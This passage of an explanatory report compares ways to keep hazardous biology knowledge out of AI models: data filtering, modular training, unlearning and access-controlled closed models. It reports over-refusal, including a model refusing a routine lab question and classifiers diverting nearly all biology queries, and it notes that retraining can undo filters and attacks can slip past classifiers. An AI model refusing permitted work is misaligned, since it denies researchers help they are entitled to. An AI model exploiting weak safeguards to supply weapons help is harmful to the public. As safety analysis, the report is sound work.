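because GRAM stores each subject in a module that the company can switch off. At $62,500 a run, five filtered versions cost $312,500 and a GRAM model costs about $62,500. If a run costs $100 million, the figures are $500 million and $100 million. Some customers may need two or three subjects at once, and covering all 16 combinations by filtering would cost $1.6 billion.

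This comparison assumes that the company pretrains every filtered version from scratch. It could instead pretrain one model without any of the four subjects, then make four copies and train each on one subject. Roland and colleagues tested this approach, called branching, with the same total compute as one ordinary run. The table compares the methods for models with 800 million weights.

| Method | Training compute for five versions | Weights to store |
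|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 runs | 4 billion |
| Branching into full copies | 1 run | 4 billion |
| GRAM | 1 run | 1 billion |

Branching performed about as well as filtering when every document had a label, so GRAM's fivefold reduction in training applies only against the alternative that needs the most training. Unlike full copies, GRAM also lets the company combine subjects freely and run only one model. Five separate models each need chips ready to answer requests, which is inefficient if only a few laboratories use the virology version. Small add-ons to a single filtered model also avoid this problem, but they work less well when combined.

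These figures understate how hard GRAM would be to introduce. Roland and colleagues expect that using it in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production version of Claude and is not sure it ever will.

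Unlearning is a cheaper way to make a second version, and may be good enough if both versions stay closed.

### Hazards recognised after training

Developers can filter out a hazard only if they recognise it before pretraining, but they often find out how dangerous a model might be by testing it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to activate stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons. By then, filtering could only have helped a later model.

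A developer who notices the problem partway through pretraining can filter the remaining text, but Rathi and Radford found that a late start makes filtering much less effective. GRAM has a similar limitation because the developer must choose its modules' subjects before training. UNDO can start from a finished model, but matching perfect filtering took more than half the compute of a new run.

If a developer discovers a hazardous capability after training, the practical choices are to unlearn it, restrict access to the model or train a new one. The developer can quickly unlearn the capability or restrict access while preparing to train a new model. If the weights are already public, releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people have downloaded.

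Filters can also become outdated. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August 2025, with the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material it had built for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Reuse avoids most of the labelling work, but a filter built for one list of hazards may miss hazards that researchers recognise later. OpenAI does not say whether it updated the filters.

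A drug company can also start with the quicker route, resolving a racemate to get a single enantiomer for early tests while its chemists look for a selective catalyst. Monsanto first made L-DOPA by separating the racemate, then switched to asymmetric hydrogenation. It lost material by switching later, but the early L-DOPA was no less durable than the later product. With models, the hazardous capability may be much easier to restore in an unlearned model used as a stopgap than in the filtered model that replaces it.

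### What developers say they do

In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that it filtered harmful content from a text corpus of trillions of tokens, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Neither the card nor OpenAI's study of worst-case risks reports how much text the filters removed or what their error rates were. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss kept its biology ability because filtering works poorly in large models or because these filters missed too much.

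Chen and colleagues are more open about their methods. They describe six kinds of classifier and give the threshold they chose. At that threshold, the model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%. But they describe the model only as medium-sized, and don't say what share of the text they removed or whether Anthropic uses the filter for the versions of Claude it sells.

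Google also filters the training data for its open-weight Gemma models, according to Maiwald and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements by several frontier developers in 2025. None of the developers said precisely what or how much they had filtered, how they had done it, or how they had judged the result. Biderman told Fortune that companies avoid revealing how they pretrain models because of competition and concerns about copyright.

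Safety is also a reason for some secrecy, since a collection of everything a filter removed would be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed text as a precaution. But safety is a weak reason to withhold summary figures such as the percentage of documents removed and the filter's error rate, which would help outsiders judge the safeguard without giving an attacker the removed text.

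Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms that include plants, animals and fungi). The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers showed that this made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's missing abilities by training it on the excluded genomes, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much of the loss they had reversed.

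*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes filtering as the safeguard that developers of such models rely on to prevent misuse. Some developers have also used it to justify releasing the weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a study by Maiwald and colleagues. Filtering alone is a weak justification, because retraining undid the filter with few resources in that study.

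### Keeping the knowledge in closed models

Dual-use knowledge is useful to the people who defend against the hazard, so removing it from every model would hinder their work. Developers can instead keep it in closed models and control who can use them. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a later version.

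Leading general models also retain a lot of biological ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High biological and chemical capability. In biology, OpenAI uses this label for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI still relies on safeguards around the models, whatever filtering it applied to their training data.

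The main advantage of safeguards such as classifiers is that a company can change them without another pretraining run. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' rules over several weeks and cut these diversions by about 85%. If Anthropic had instead removed too much biology from the pretraining data, restoring it would have required more training.

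A company can also tighten safeguards quickly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its external classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30. By the final report on November 13, it had tested an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards refused these requests throughout the testing.

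O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past a company's classifiers even when the weights are closed. Filtering could therefore be useful in a closed model that serves the general public, with the dual-use knowledge available only in a separate version for vetted users.

Controls also hinder legitimate users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test with a routine question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. An expert scored two of the open models' answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, about twice as much as Opus 5.5's refusal. The test used only one question and one judge, but it shows how strict controls can send researchers to open models, where the developer has no control over use.

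Keeping a hazardous capability in closed models protects the public only if open models lack it. A developer can release a filtered model openly and keep a more capable one closed, which needn't take an extra training run if it was going to train two models anyway. But one developer's filtering does little if another openly releases an equally capable, unfiltered model.

Outsiders may also be able to rebuild a specialised model that a developer has kept closed. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can do this reliably, withholding the weights will offer less protection, and controlling access to the most dangerous training data will matter more.
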